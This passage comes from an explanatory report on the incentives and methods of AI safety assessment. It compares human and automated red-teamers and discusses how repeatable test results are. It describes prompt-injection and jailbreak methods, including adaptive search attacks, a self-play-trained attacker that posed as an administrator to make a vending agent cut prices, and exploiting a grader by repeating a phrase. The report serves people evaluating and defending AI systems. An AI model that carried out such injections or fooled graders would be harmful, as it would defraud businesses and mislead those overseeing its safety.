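Plants in the new scheme also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Those plants faced the greatest risk of severe penalties, since the regulator ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

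In terms of the inequality, random assignment and central payment brought d close to zero, and back-checks raised q. Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so they could not measure what each contributed. But reported pollution in the new scheme jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy pay began, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that central payment would work alone, since plants could still look for a lenient auditor.

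### When bond issuers began to pay

The invented readings in Gujarat are an extreme case. Credit ratings are closer to most AI safety reports because they rest on expert judgement, which an assessor can skew slightly without making anything up. A rating agency judges how likely a company is to repay the bonds it issues. Moody's began charging the issuing companies for ratings in 1970. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974, then switched to charging issuers as well.

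*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P switched to charging issuers, after which S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general change in bond quality cannot explain the rise. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a generous rating.

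Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. In a 2011 summary of the study, Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved an issuer $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. A bias this small would be hard to spot in any one rating, and it was detectable only because a second agency had rated every bond.

S&P's higher ratings may have been more accurate, if its earlier ones were too harsh. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann 2011) provides evidence against that explanation in a related case. Companies that had used an agency for longer got better ratings than similar companies, but they defaulted just as often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

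Making someone else pay can also shift the bias instead of removing it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that investor-paid ratings may favour the paying investors' own positions, though scrutiny from sophisticated investors in the rated company can offset this. Brundage and colleagues list several alternative payers for AI audits, including insurers, a regulator-run fund, an industry levy and large business customers. They see insurers as natural candidates because insurers profit from measuring risk accurately, but an insurer might still prefer a negative report to justify a higher premium. Brundage and colleagues recommend research and do not pick a model, which seems right given how little evidence there is on the alternatives.

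### What carries over to AI testing

AI assessors face almost the same incentive problem as Gujarat's pollution auditors. A client can usually decline to hire an assessor again, and in voluntary testing no regulator assigns a replacement. Gujarat's certification and rotation rules failed to prevent widespread false reporting, so similar rules for AI assessors may achieve little unless someone also checks the work. There is no comparable experiment on AI assessors, and the pollution figures are not evidence that AI assessors falsify results at anything like Gujarat's rate.

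The remedy is harder to copy in AI safety testing. An engineer could return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment, but AI safety often has no true value to check a result against. If two firms test the shop's agent and only one gets a voucher, the other may have been lenient, unlucky or less skilled. If neither gets one, both may have missed the same weakness.

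Back-checks can still work for some findings. A second tester can replay an attack that supposedly produced a voucher and look for the voucher in the shop's records. They can also retry the attacks that the first tester reported as failures, if they have the same version of the agent and a full log. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to record their procedures, evidence and reasoning in enough detail for another auditor to verify the results. Such checks would expose invented or omitted results, but would do much less to settle whether a misleading answer about returns was a minor or serious fault.

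When nobody knows what faults a system has, one option is to plant some. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract, which Rahman proposed in 2012, where the person paying for monitoring secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. They treated back-checks as a good substitute because pollution varies on its own. Rahman's idea may suit AI testing better. The shop could give the tester a copy of its agent with a hidden weakness, such as a phrase that always unlocks a voucher, and pay a bonus for finding it. Researchers, including Sheshadri and colleagues, already train models with hidden behaviours to compare auditing tools. However, a tester might become good at finding planted faults but remain poor at finding real ones.

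Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable assessors. In its first year, the Gujarat experiment drew on 42 audit firms, all certified to take the same measurements. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on safety evaluation of frontier AI, and many of their organisations specialise, for example in deception or biological risks, so a random draw could send the wrong experts. Assessors also need time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where this takes a long time. Random assignment looks more practical for customer-service chatbots like the shop's, because many security firms could test them.

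Finally, Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could shut a plant, whereas the report on the shop's agent goes to the shop itself. More truthful reports may change little if nobody who reads them can impose a penalty. Even in Gujarat, they changed behavior only at the plants that faced the harshest penalties.

### When the product is software

A platform vendor depends on the shop renewing its subscription, which gives it a reason to make the results look good. It doesn't usually write an overall report on the shop's agent that it could soften, but it decides which attacks run by default, how strictly the grader judges replies and which results the dashboard flags.

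Small changes to these settings can have a large effect. Suppose a platform scores 1,000 of the agent's replies using PRISM Eval's scale, on which 4 is full compliance with a harmful request, and 40 replies score 3 and 20 score 4. The attacker's success rate is 6% if scores of 3 and above count as successes, but 2% if only 4s count. Both rates are accurate, and the shop's managers will probably prefer the lower one.

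Older software-testing tools show how customers' preferences can shape a product without anyone intending to mislead. Coverity sold a program that searches other companies' code for bugs, and its makers described the business in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*. According to a 2019 summary of that article, programmers who didn't understand a warning would dismiss it as a false alarm even when the bug was real. Coverity therefore avoided highly sophisticated analyses, whose results were hard to explain. CodeSecure, another vendor, acknowledges in *Measuring the Value of Static Analysis Tool Deployments* that users prefer tools and settings with few false alarms, at the risk of missing real defects.

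An AI testing vendor may be tempted to flag fewer borderline replies, because this saves the customer work and makes the customer's product look better. A vendor that also sells guardrails may be tempted to flag more. In either case, the customer can learn more by asking for results at several flagging thresholds than by asking whether the vendor is independent.

The shop can also mislead others without any help from the vendor. A company that wants a more favorable report from a hired expert has to find another expert, but with a platform it can change the settings, quickly rerun the test and show its board the better result. One remedy is to register the methods and criteria before seeing any data, as scientists often do. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for audits. It would suit platforms particularly well, because software can store the settings and time of every run, including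 those with unfavorable results. Those records are stronger evidence if the shop cannot delete them.

Software brings another kind of dependence, which has nothing to do with money. If the platform's grader uses the same underlying model as the shop's agent, the two may share blind spots. An instruction that fools the agent might also fool the grader, which would then mark the attack as harmless. Ghanem and Al-Bander adapt a formula from survey statistics to show how little extra graders may help:

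effective number of graders = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of graders and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With a correlation of 0.5, ten graders are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises the total above two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided roughly two independent votes, so using different families may help less than a buyer would expect. A human reviewer or a simple rule, such as checking whether a voucher exists, shares none of the agent's components, though people and models can still struggle with the same difficult cases.

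### Facts, conclusions and the right to publish

Even when a tester is free to publish, readers may be unable to judge the result. Buck Shlegeris (2026) of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, drew two distinctions on the forum LessWrong that help explain why.

The first distinction is between generating facts and analysing evidence. Attacking a model and counting the successes generates a fact. Analysing evidence means using that count, along with the company's monitoring records and plans, to judge how dangerous the situation is. Shlegeris thinks the two jobs need quite different skills and that it isn't obvious any one organisation should do both. He criticises papers on AI auditing, including the one by Brundage and colleagues, for conflating the two. He also expects outsiders to generate only a small part of the facts that matter in the period of greatest risk, with the company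 reporting the rest. An analyst with no financial ties to the company may therefore still depend on it for most of the evidence.

The second distinction is whether an assessor publishes the facts behind a conclusion or examines private facts and publishes only the conclusion. Shlegeris called the latter "evidence-laundering", though he didn't mean it as criticism and planned to find a better name. He applies the term when a conclusion relies on facts that the report leaves out. It covers "based on private facts, things look ok", but not a plainly stated result, even if readers have to trust that the assessor isn't lying. The missing facts may be the company's secrets, as he says of METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, or the assessor's own, as he says of dangerous-capability tests by METR and UK AISI.

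A hired firm's report on the shop's agent might contain both a new fact, such as "Ten of our 50 planted instructions produced a voucher", and an analysis, such as "The agent is ready for launch". To reach that conclusion, the firm has to weigh those ten instructions against the £10 limit and the chance that staff would notice. The shop's managers can read both and disagree with the conclusion. If the shop publishes only the conclusion, its customers can't see the facts behind it, even though the firm hid nothing from the shop.

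A dashboard mostly presents facts, such as 30 vouchers in 1,000 attempts. A green "low risk" label beside them is a conclusion, and the vendor probably wrote the rule behind it before it knew of the shop. If the vendor keeps its attacks and its grader's instructions secret, even the shop cannot check what the label means. There can be a good reason for this secrecy, as there is for keeping an assessor's test questions private. But customers who see only the label in an advertisement lack the dashboard's figures as well as the attacks and the grader's instructions.

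Assessors have more room to be lenient in their conclusions than in their counts, which is a reason to publish the facts wherever possible. But some facts would help attackers, and NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a US government review, records an industry group's warning that forcing companies to publish their internal assessments would make those assessments less thorough. The group represents software companies, which have an interest in saying so, but the incentive it describes is plausible. Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which the board receives the full report, the company publishes a summary, and the auditor states that the summary is fair. An auditor who can refuse to sign has some protection against selective quotation. Contracts differ widely in whether they give assessors similar protection.

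Assessors also have to decide how to treat information that a company withholds. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without good reason, so that companies don't benefit from refusing. Shlegeris sees a drawback to this approach. AI Lab Watch, a site that scores developers on safety, at first gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then considered the site less credible. They would have found a score based on a best guess easier to accept, but that method would have benefited any company that was hiding poor practices.

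Under Shlegeris's post, a commenter compared assessors to someone whose sibling confides in them only if they promise not to tell their parents. The commenter also cited Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that stayed quiet about fraud at the energy company Enron because Enron was too valuable a client to lose. Shlegeris agreed that the tension was "pretty concerning", but said Redwood mostly avoids it because Redwood does not depend much on official relationships with developers. He wrote that losing those relationships "would be a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

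He is in effect arguing that Redwood's V is small, which is persuasive for the kind of work Redwood does. An organisation that reviews evidence a developer has already made public can carry on without the developer's goodwill, but a firm that earns its living by testing unreleased models depends on it.

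## Experiments and logs comparing human and automated attackers

Even a fully independent assessor still has to find the faults. The detection model assumed that human experts have a better chance of finding a fault on each attempt and that software makes more attempts. Since 2024, several studies have had people and software attack the same AI systems and counted the successes. People did far better in some studies and software did far better in others, and much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers set up each test.

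### Conversations and single messages

In 2024, human testers had a large lead over automated attackers at jailbreaking language models, or getting them to give help that their developers trained them to refuse. Li, Han and colleagues compared human testers with six attack programs in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. The researchers worked at Scale AI, a company whose red teams test models commercially.

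The targets were versions of one small open model with different defences, and the goal was to get answers to 240 harmful requests. Up to three testers could try each request, with 30 minutes each. Another person and then an AI grader checked each apparent success. Against three of the defences, people succeeded on 52%, 75% and 88% of the requests. The six programs succeeded on 8%, 10% and 68%, even though a request counted as a success if any one of them got an answer. People also succeeded on 70% of requests against a fourth defence, whose makers had reported no successful automated attacks.

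Every program had to succeed with a single message, however, while people could hold a conversation, and about 92% of the people's successes took more than one turn. Two of the programs had a different advantage, white-box access. Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human red teaming is superior, and they note that human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more. The study is better evidence that conversations expose weaknesses than that human attackers do, and attack software can now hold conversations too.

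### Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

The gap between people and software also depends on which software a tester runs. Many developers test a defence with a static test set, a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapt to the target. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

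One of these methods was a search program. A language model wrote eight versions of an attack, and the program tried each on the target. A second model scored each attempt from 1 to 10 based on the target's responses. The program then showed the first model a selection of past attempts with their scores, including the most promising, and the model wrote eight more. The program could query the target up to 800 times in each scenario, though progress usually stopped after 100 to 200 queries.

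The figures below are the shares of prompt-injection scenarios in which an attack succeeded. The fixed attack comes with AgentDojo, a public set of test tasks for AI agents.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
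| PIGuard (a separate model screens incoming text) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor (Google's commercial filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares its actions) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so it could not show whether any of the defences helped. Half of the successful searches against the undefended model needed 58 queries or fewer. A static test mostly checks that a defence stops attacks the defence's inventors already knew about. If the shoe shop's platform only replays a stock list of attacks, it could report a 0% success rate for an agent that an adaptive program would break within the hour.

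Adaptive software can also learn to exploit the scoring. While attacking one defence, a program raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. The higher score was not useful evidence about the defence, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand.

### One program against a crowd

To test human attackers, Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text for the organisers to place in material that an agent would read, then watched the agent's reasoning and actions. They did not know which defence, if any, protected the agent. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), so contestants kept trying to shorten attacks that had worked.

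The search program and the contestants had 29 scenarios in common. In each one, at least one contestant succeeded, while the program succeeded in about 20 (69%). But this compares a single run of one program with hundreds of people. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program had a higher success rate than the other two.

More runs would probably have helped the program, because its results varied a lot from one run to the next. If runs were independent, a second would raise its success rate from 69% to about 90%, and a third to about 97%. The gain would be smaller if the program fails some scenarios every time. The human results are also only a rough point of comparison, because contestants' skills varied widely and they put more effort into some scenarios than others.

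The shop would hire two or three experts rather than a crowd of 500, so the 100% figure is a better guide to what a public contest would find than to what a typical managed service would.

In larger contests, crowds achieve such results even though most of their attempts fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition run by the AI security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models without the user noticing. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) worked. Every model failed at least once, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 independent attempts, and the average contestant made nearly 600 across all the models.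 Nasr and colleagues cite an earlier public contest, described by Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), as part of their evidence that expert attackers routinely outperform automated ones.

A platform can also add attacks from such contests to its library, but their usefulness depends on which models they worked on. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the reverse. The organisers also published 95 attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen and on none of the closed models. A closed model could get a perfect score against a library like that, and the shop would learn little from the result.

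The number of successes in a contest can also be misleading. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, 29% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, and 44% succeeded when Spotlighting protected it. The increase is more likely to have come from people with a working attack submitting shorter and shorter versions, each counted as another success, than from the defence making attacks easier. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger number of findings from a red team may include one attack repeated many times.

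Public contests still attract money. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company offered $300,000 in prizes in October 2026.

### Success per attempt and success per person

Crucible, a free practice site from the security firm Dreadnode, most clearly shows the difference between a 3% success rate and a model that always fails eventually. Its users try to trick language models, for example into revealing a secret password. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

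Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded. But when Mulla and colleagues counted each user's work on each challenge as one case, users succeeded in 48.79% of cases. Users made about 32 attempts per case on average. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0197)^32 ≈ 0.47

This is very close to the real figure, but partly by luck. On the easiest challenge, 28.14% of attempts succeeded, so 32 attempts would almost certainly be enough. On the hardest, only 0.03% did, so 32 attempts would have about a 1% chance of succeeding. The hardest challenge also drew 55,201 attempts, more than a quarter of the total, which pulled down the average. The median user made 18 attempts across all challenges, while one user made 37,698. The formula explains why the two rates are so far apart, but it would poorly predict the result of any one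 challenge.

Using the same data, a vendor could tell the shop that 2% of attacks on its agent succeed, while a consultant could say that half of determined attackers get through.

Mulla and colleagues also compared users who typed their attacks with users who wrote programs to send them. Users succeeded in 47.6% of cases when they worked only by hand and in 69.5% when they used automation. They used automation in 347 cases, about 5% of the total. The success rate was 76.9% in the 160 cases that were purely automated and 63.1% in the 187 that mixed automation with manual work.

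These figures favor automation, but users chose their own methods rather than being assigned them at random. People who can write an attack program may also know more about language models, which would make automation look better than it is. However, users had little reason to write a program for a challenge they could solve in minutes, so automation was more common on harder challenges, which would make it look worse than it is. Successful users took a median of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, a difference that probably reflects which challenges they chose to automate as well as the speed of the methods.

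The labels are a further problem, because Mulla and colleagues had to infer from the logs who had used a program. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, as automated, and sessions with ten or fewer as manual. A program that succeeded on its fifth try would therefore probably have been labelled manual. A statistical model and two language models then helped to classify less obvious sessions, which counted as automated if either language model classified them that way. The number of requests was the statistical model's strongest predictor, so the "automated" label partly reflects persistence, and persistent users succeed more often whatever their method.

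The lower rate for mixed work does not show that human involvement hinders attacks. Some of those users may have written a program only after getting stuck working by hand, which would leave the mixed group with harder cases. Comparisons within single challenges avoid some of these problems, but the numbers are often tiny. On several challenges, only one or two users succeeded with automation.

Two sessions show what each method does well. In one, a user's program failed 613 times to get private data from a chatbot connected to a database, then succeeded with another small change of wording. In the other, a person got a secret on the twelfth attempt by disguising the request as a word game. Mulla and colleagues suggest that people look for promising ideas and use software to try variations on them.

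### An attacker trained by self-play

By July 2026, software had taken the lead on at least one kind of target. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. They used self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents train against each other and improve together. Each round has five steps:

1. The training program chooses a task for a defender model, such as researching a question online, and a place where an outsider could plant text, such as a web page.
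2. The attacker writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises it until it is ready to submit a final version.
3. Automatic checks give a score of zero to any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing files that an outsider could not reach.
4. The defender carries out the task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for ignoring it and finishing the task.
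5. The training program adjusts both models to make the rewarded behaviour more likely.

As the defenders learn to resist old attacks, the attacker can earn rewards only by finding new ones. In early trials with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow range of tricks, so OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses. It started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as it does for the same type of training on its main models.

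OpenAI then tested GPT-Red in its own replica of the Gray Swan competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026).

Wallace and colleagues describe the human figure as an average attack success rate, so it seems to be an average across people's attacks, not the combined result of a crowd. If each person independently had a 13% chance of success in each scenario, at least one of 14 people would succeed in about 86% of scenarios (1 − 0.87^14). A real crowd would probably do less well, because some scenarios are hard for everyone.

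GPT-Red also had more feedback than many attackers get. It could test attacks on the target before submitting one, and in training it often received the target's word probabilities, a form of grey-box access. In Wallace and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.5, which lacked the special training, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better once it could query the target. This suggests that part of GPT-Red's lead comes from testing attacks on the target rather than from self-play.

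Two further tests used more realistic targets. One target was an AI agent from the company Andon Labs that sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers for a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation, then attacked the live agent by posing as a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, and to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents. It also cancelled another customer's order. A customer looking for a discount might try something similar on the shoe shop's agent.

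In the other test, GPT-Red tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten tasks. GPT-5.5 attempted the same tasks with the same tools, and each model had three runs. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red continued to make progress. Both tests show that GPT-Red can break working systems, but neither included human attackers, so they don't show whether it does so better than people.

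OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. In the replica competition, GPT-Red's success rate against the new model fell below 4%. OpenAI also replayed the attacks people had written for the original competition, and none of them truly worked on GPT-5.6. But a replay is a static test, and the same people might do better if they could adapt their attacks to the new model.

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red is not always better than human red teamers, who may think of scenarios or attack types that it misses. It has also had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. OpenAI keeps the model internal so that criminals cannot use it, so neither the shop nor a firm it hires can use it.

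Smaller trained attackers may succeed less often on unfamiliar goals. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that training raised the attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had trained on, but only from 21% to 29% on unfamiliar ones. GPT-Red's 84% on new scenarios suggests that larger and more varied training carries over better, though those scenarios still involved prompt injection, its speciality.

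### Software against the best human entry

A more recent result compares software with the best that a group of people could find. Through bug bounties, Anthropic pays outsiders who report flaws in the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic had set the goal of building a red-teaming method that "outperforms the collective contributions from the hundreds of participants".

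In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this goal ahead of schedule. The company compared its automated system with the best human submission on eight questions and three generations of filters, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system won 23 and tied one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

The human side was the best entry rather than an average, which answers one objection to the GPT-Red figures. But the 24 comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same eight questions. Anthropic also built the attacker, owned the filters and judged the results. It plans to publish a fuller account, which could include how much access the software had and what it cost to run.

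### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | People | Software | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Up to three professionals per request | Six programs limited to one message | A small model with three defences | People 52–88%, software 8–68% of requests |
| Mulla and colleagues | Users working by hand | Users who chose automation | 30 puzzles | People 47.6%, automation 69.5% of cases |
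| Nasr and colleagues | A crowd, counted together | One run of a search program | 29 agent scenarios | People 100%, software 69% of scenarios |
| OpenAI | Contestants, apparently averaged | GPT-Red, with practice on the target | Agents using GPT-5.1 | People 13%, software 84% of scenarios |
| Anthropic | The best bounty entry | An internal system | Filters for biological weapons | Software won 23 of 24 comparisons and tied one |

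A study comparing human and automated attackers can reach opposite results depending on whether it scores people individually or as a group. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, people beat the search program when all contestants were counted as one attacker, but two of the three people who tried every scenario lost to it. For a buyer, the relevant comparison is between the software and the number of experts the buyer can afford.

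None of the studies gave human and automated attackers the same budget. Software makes hundreds of attempts cheaply, while a person's time is expensive, so equal numbers of attempts would favour people and equal spending would often favour software. Li and colleagues limited people by time and programs by number of steps, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other.

Feedback helps both human and automated attackers. If they can read the agent's actions instead of seeing only a refusal, they can tell which part of an attack failed. The shop controls how much feedback attackers get in its own tests, so it could give hired experts a practice copy of its agent and the full logs, and connect its platform to the same information.

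The type of target also matters, because software does well when success is easy to check and it can try many variations, as with a voucher that either appears in the shop's records or does not. The comparisons mostly used targets of this kind. Organisers had also already decided what the attacker should achieve, and often where to attack. In the detection model, such contests measure p, the chance that an attempt exposes a weakness within reach, but provide little information about coverage. They do not test whether a person or a program is better at noticing a danger that nobody had listed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which examines when attack success rates can be compared, still considers manual red teaming critical for finding new kinds of attack.

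Both attackers and targets have changed quickly. The programs that did worse than people in 2024 were far weaker than GPT-Red, and GPT-Red's success rate fell from 84% against GPT-5.1 to under 4% against GPT-5.6. Recent results favour software for well-defined attacks, but each success rate applies only to the attacker and target tested.

### What a buyer still cannot look up

None of these studies compares a commercial managed service with a commercial testing platform on the same system. Li and colleagues used professional red teamers, the closest match to a managed service's staff, but compared them with research programs run on default settings. The competitions relied on volunteers seeking prizes, and Crucible's users were practising. OpenAI and Anthropic tested their own systems, which the shop cannot buy. The shop therefore cannot infer from GPT-Red's 84% what a subscription would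 find, or from the crowd's 100% what three weeks of expert work would find.

The shop could run a small trial instead. The experts and the platform would get identical copies of the agent, the same logs and the same budget. Someone who did not know which side had reported each attack would replay the attacks and group those that exploited the same weakness. The shop could set some goals in advance, such as obtaining a voucher, but it should leave part of the brief open to see which side finds problems the shop had not thought of.

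## How repeatable automated test results are

Replaying an attack does not always settle whether it works, because a planted instruction that wins a voucher on Monday may fail on Tuesday. Platforms make it easy to run a test again, but the second result may differ from the first. People can mean three different things by repeating a test:

- Rerunning it: the same people run the same test with the same settings. The shop sends its agent the same 50 planted instructions again.
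- Reproducing it elsewhere: somebody else runs the test from the written record, using their own accounts and equipment.
- Confirming it by another method: a different test leads to the same conclusion. Experts who have never seen the 50 instructions also find that a review can make the agent issue a voucher.

A test can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a fixed list of old attacks may give the same result every night, yet an expert using other methods may reach the opposite conclusion.

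"Rerunning" a test can mean different things. *CXBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for customer-service agents, distinguishes between running a task again, regrading a saved conversation and recalculating the statistics from saved verdicts. Only recalculating is sure to give the same numbers. A vendor that advertises reproducible results could mean any of the three, so the shop should ask which one it means.

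### Why the same test gives different answers

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested fairly small models and found that their decisions to refuse flipped at average rates of 7.8% at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature one. A single try agreed with the verdict from repeated tries 92.5% of the time. Larger models may be steadier, but the paper did not test them.

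Setting the temperature to zero reduces variation between runs but does not remove it. One reason is that providers process requests in batches, which can affect the output, according to *Best Practice* (July 2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes.

The model can also change without the tester knowing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated graders, left out closed models partly because their owners often update or withdraw them without notice. Two providers may also serve the same model with different length limits or degrees of compression, so someone who repeats a test under the same model name may be testing something slightly different.

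Changes to the platform's attack library can look like changes in the agent. Suppose 100 old attacks succeed 2% of the time, and the vendor adds 20 new ones that succeed 20% of the time. The headline rate rises from 2% to 5%, although the agent has not changed. Running the old and new libraries side by side once would show the cause. A new grader can also change the rate, even on identical conversations.

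Most of these problems affect experts too.

| What varies | Does it affect expert work? | What a rerun needs on record |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Yes, an expert's attack may work only once in ten tries | Temperature, other settings, and tries per attack |
| The model and the agent | Yes | Model version, provider, date, and the agent's instructions and data |
| The attacks | Yes, because experts learn, tire and differ in skill | Exact messages, tool version, and any model that wrote the attacks |
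| The grader | Yes, because people disagree about borderline replies | Grader version, instructions, threshold, and every verdict |
| The starting state | Yes, an earlier attack may leave a planted review behind | A saved copy of the system to restore before each attempt |

### What 300 clean attempts show

Suppose the shop makes 300 attempts and none produces a voucher. The dashboard shows 0%, but the true rate may be higher. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

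1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, so the shop would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to lower the bound to 0.1%. At a failure rate just under 1%, 10,000 attempts by real customers would cost the shop nearly 100 vouchers, or almost £1,000.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the shop sent ten instructions 30 times each, and all 30 copies of an instruction succeed or fail together, it has only ten independent results, and the upper bound is about 26%.

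The bound also applies only to attacks like those the tester tried. MetaSecAlign, a defence that trains a model to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with an adaptive search. Repeating the fixed attacks thousands more times would have made the 2% estimate more precise without revealing the weakness.

Chance also complicates comparisons between releases. Suppose the agent gives out 30 vouchers in 1,000 attempts in March and 42 in April, after an update. If the update had no effect, a gap at least that large would still appear about 15% of the time, so the shop should rerun both versions before concluding that the update weakened the agent.

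### Several tools on the same systems

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the best recent comparison of tools, ran PyRIT, Promptfoo, DeepTeam and a tool from Dreadnode on 46 attack scenarios in ten open-source applications, including a shopping agent and a banking assistant. The researchers ran each tool three times on each scenario, restoring the application to a saved state before every run. They used separate programs instead of the tools' own graders to check what had happened, for example whether customer data had been sent out in an email.

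PyRIT, Promptfoo and Dreadnode each succeeded in 35 of 138 runs (25.4%), and DeepTeam succeeded in 29 (21.0%). Scores that included credit for partial leaks differed slightly among the top three, but they also varied between repetitions. PyRIT scored between 10.25 and 10.75 out of 46, while Dreadnode scored between 8.5 and 12.5. PyRIT beat Dreadnode in two repetitions and lost in the third, so a buyer who ran the comparison only once could have picked either.

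The tools succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios. In seven of these, all four tools succeeded in every run. In another four, only one tool succeeded, and only in one run. Three failed runs are weak evidence that a tool can't succeed, since a tool with a one-in-three chance of success per run would fail all three about 30% of the time. For example, Promptfoo failed in all three runs to extract a confidential memo from a workplace assistant, but Zhou and colleagues describe another run, possibly with different settings, in which it got the assistant to reveal everything.

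The four tools together covered 18 scenarios, only three more than the best single tools, and 12 scenarios were common to every tool. More repetitions might be better value than more tools, since the researchers put the cost of model use for an average PyRIT run at no more than about two cents.

None of the four tools succeeded in the remaining 28 scenarios, but this doesn't show that the applications were safe. In one banking run, a note on an invoice got the assistant to select the attacker as the payee. The assistant then asked the user to confirm, and the run ended without a payment. Promptfoo's instructions mentioned the confirmation step, but the note it wrote included nothing to get past it. Attacks through planted content also had only one injection per run, so more persistent attackers might do better.

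An older comparison shows how much reported success rates can differ between tools. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) ran Garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval on four language models for *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*. The table gives each tool's jailbreak success rate.

| Model | Garak | Giskard | PyRIT | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 73% | 57% | 8% | 51% |
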